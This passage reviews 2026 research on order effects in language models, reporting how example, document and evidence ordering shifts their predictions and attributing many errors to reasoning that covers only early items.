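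Similar effects appear when the examples are points on an unknown curve. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models the same points in different orders. A Gaussian process with fixed settings reached the same final state regardless of order, but the language models could end with different predictions.

In more recent models, the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Gemma 4 on two conflicting documents. The order of the documents moved the answer by 0.27 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the prompt's description of their sources moved it by 1.05 nats. The position effect varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headings and the amount of repeated text, so no single number describes a model's bias toward the first document.

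In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), models read up to 16 experimental results and estimated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. A classifier that the researchers had trained from an open model gave the most accurate probabilities in the study, but it had a small bias towards early evidence of about 1 deciban, enough to move a probability from 50% to 56%. In related models, writing out reasoning before answering reduced this bias by about half a deciban.

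*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) found much larger effects. The researchers asked 15 models which of two labels was more common among 2,000 short items, such as sentences with a positive or negative tone. The majority label applied to 1,100 items, and the researchers used only items that two models had labelled correctly when shown them one at a time. They arranged the same items in seven ways. For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Most models did best when the majority items came first, and the effect was still visible with only 100 items.

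Order effects may come more from incomplete reading than from faulty updating. Chen and colleagues examined 222 wrong answers with visible written reasoning. In 72%, the reasoning mainly covered items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. A model that counted only the first 200 items would always be right when the majority came first and always wrong when it came last. In a random order, it would be right more than 90% of the time. Written reasoning may not reflect everything a model computes, but the analysis of which items influenced the answer also found uneven attention across positions.

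Telling the models to process every item, or to count in groups and add up the totals, did not consistently help. Chen and colleagues suggest having a model label each item separately, then combining the labels with a method that ignores order. Two running counts would be enough for this task.
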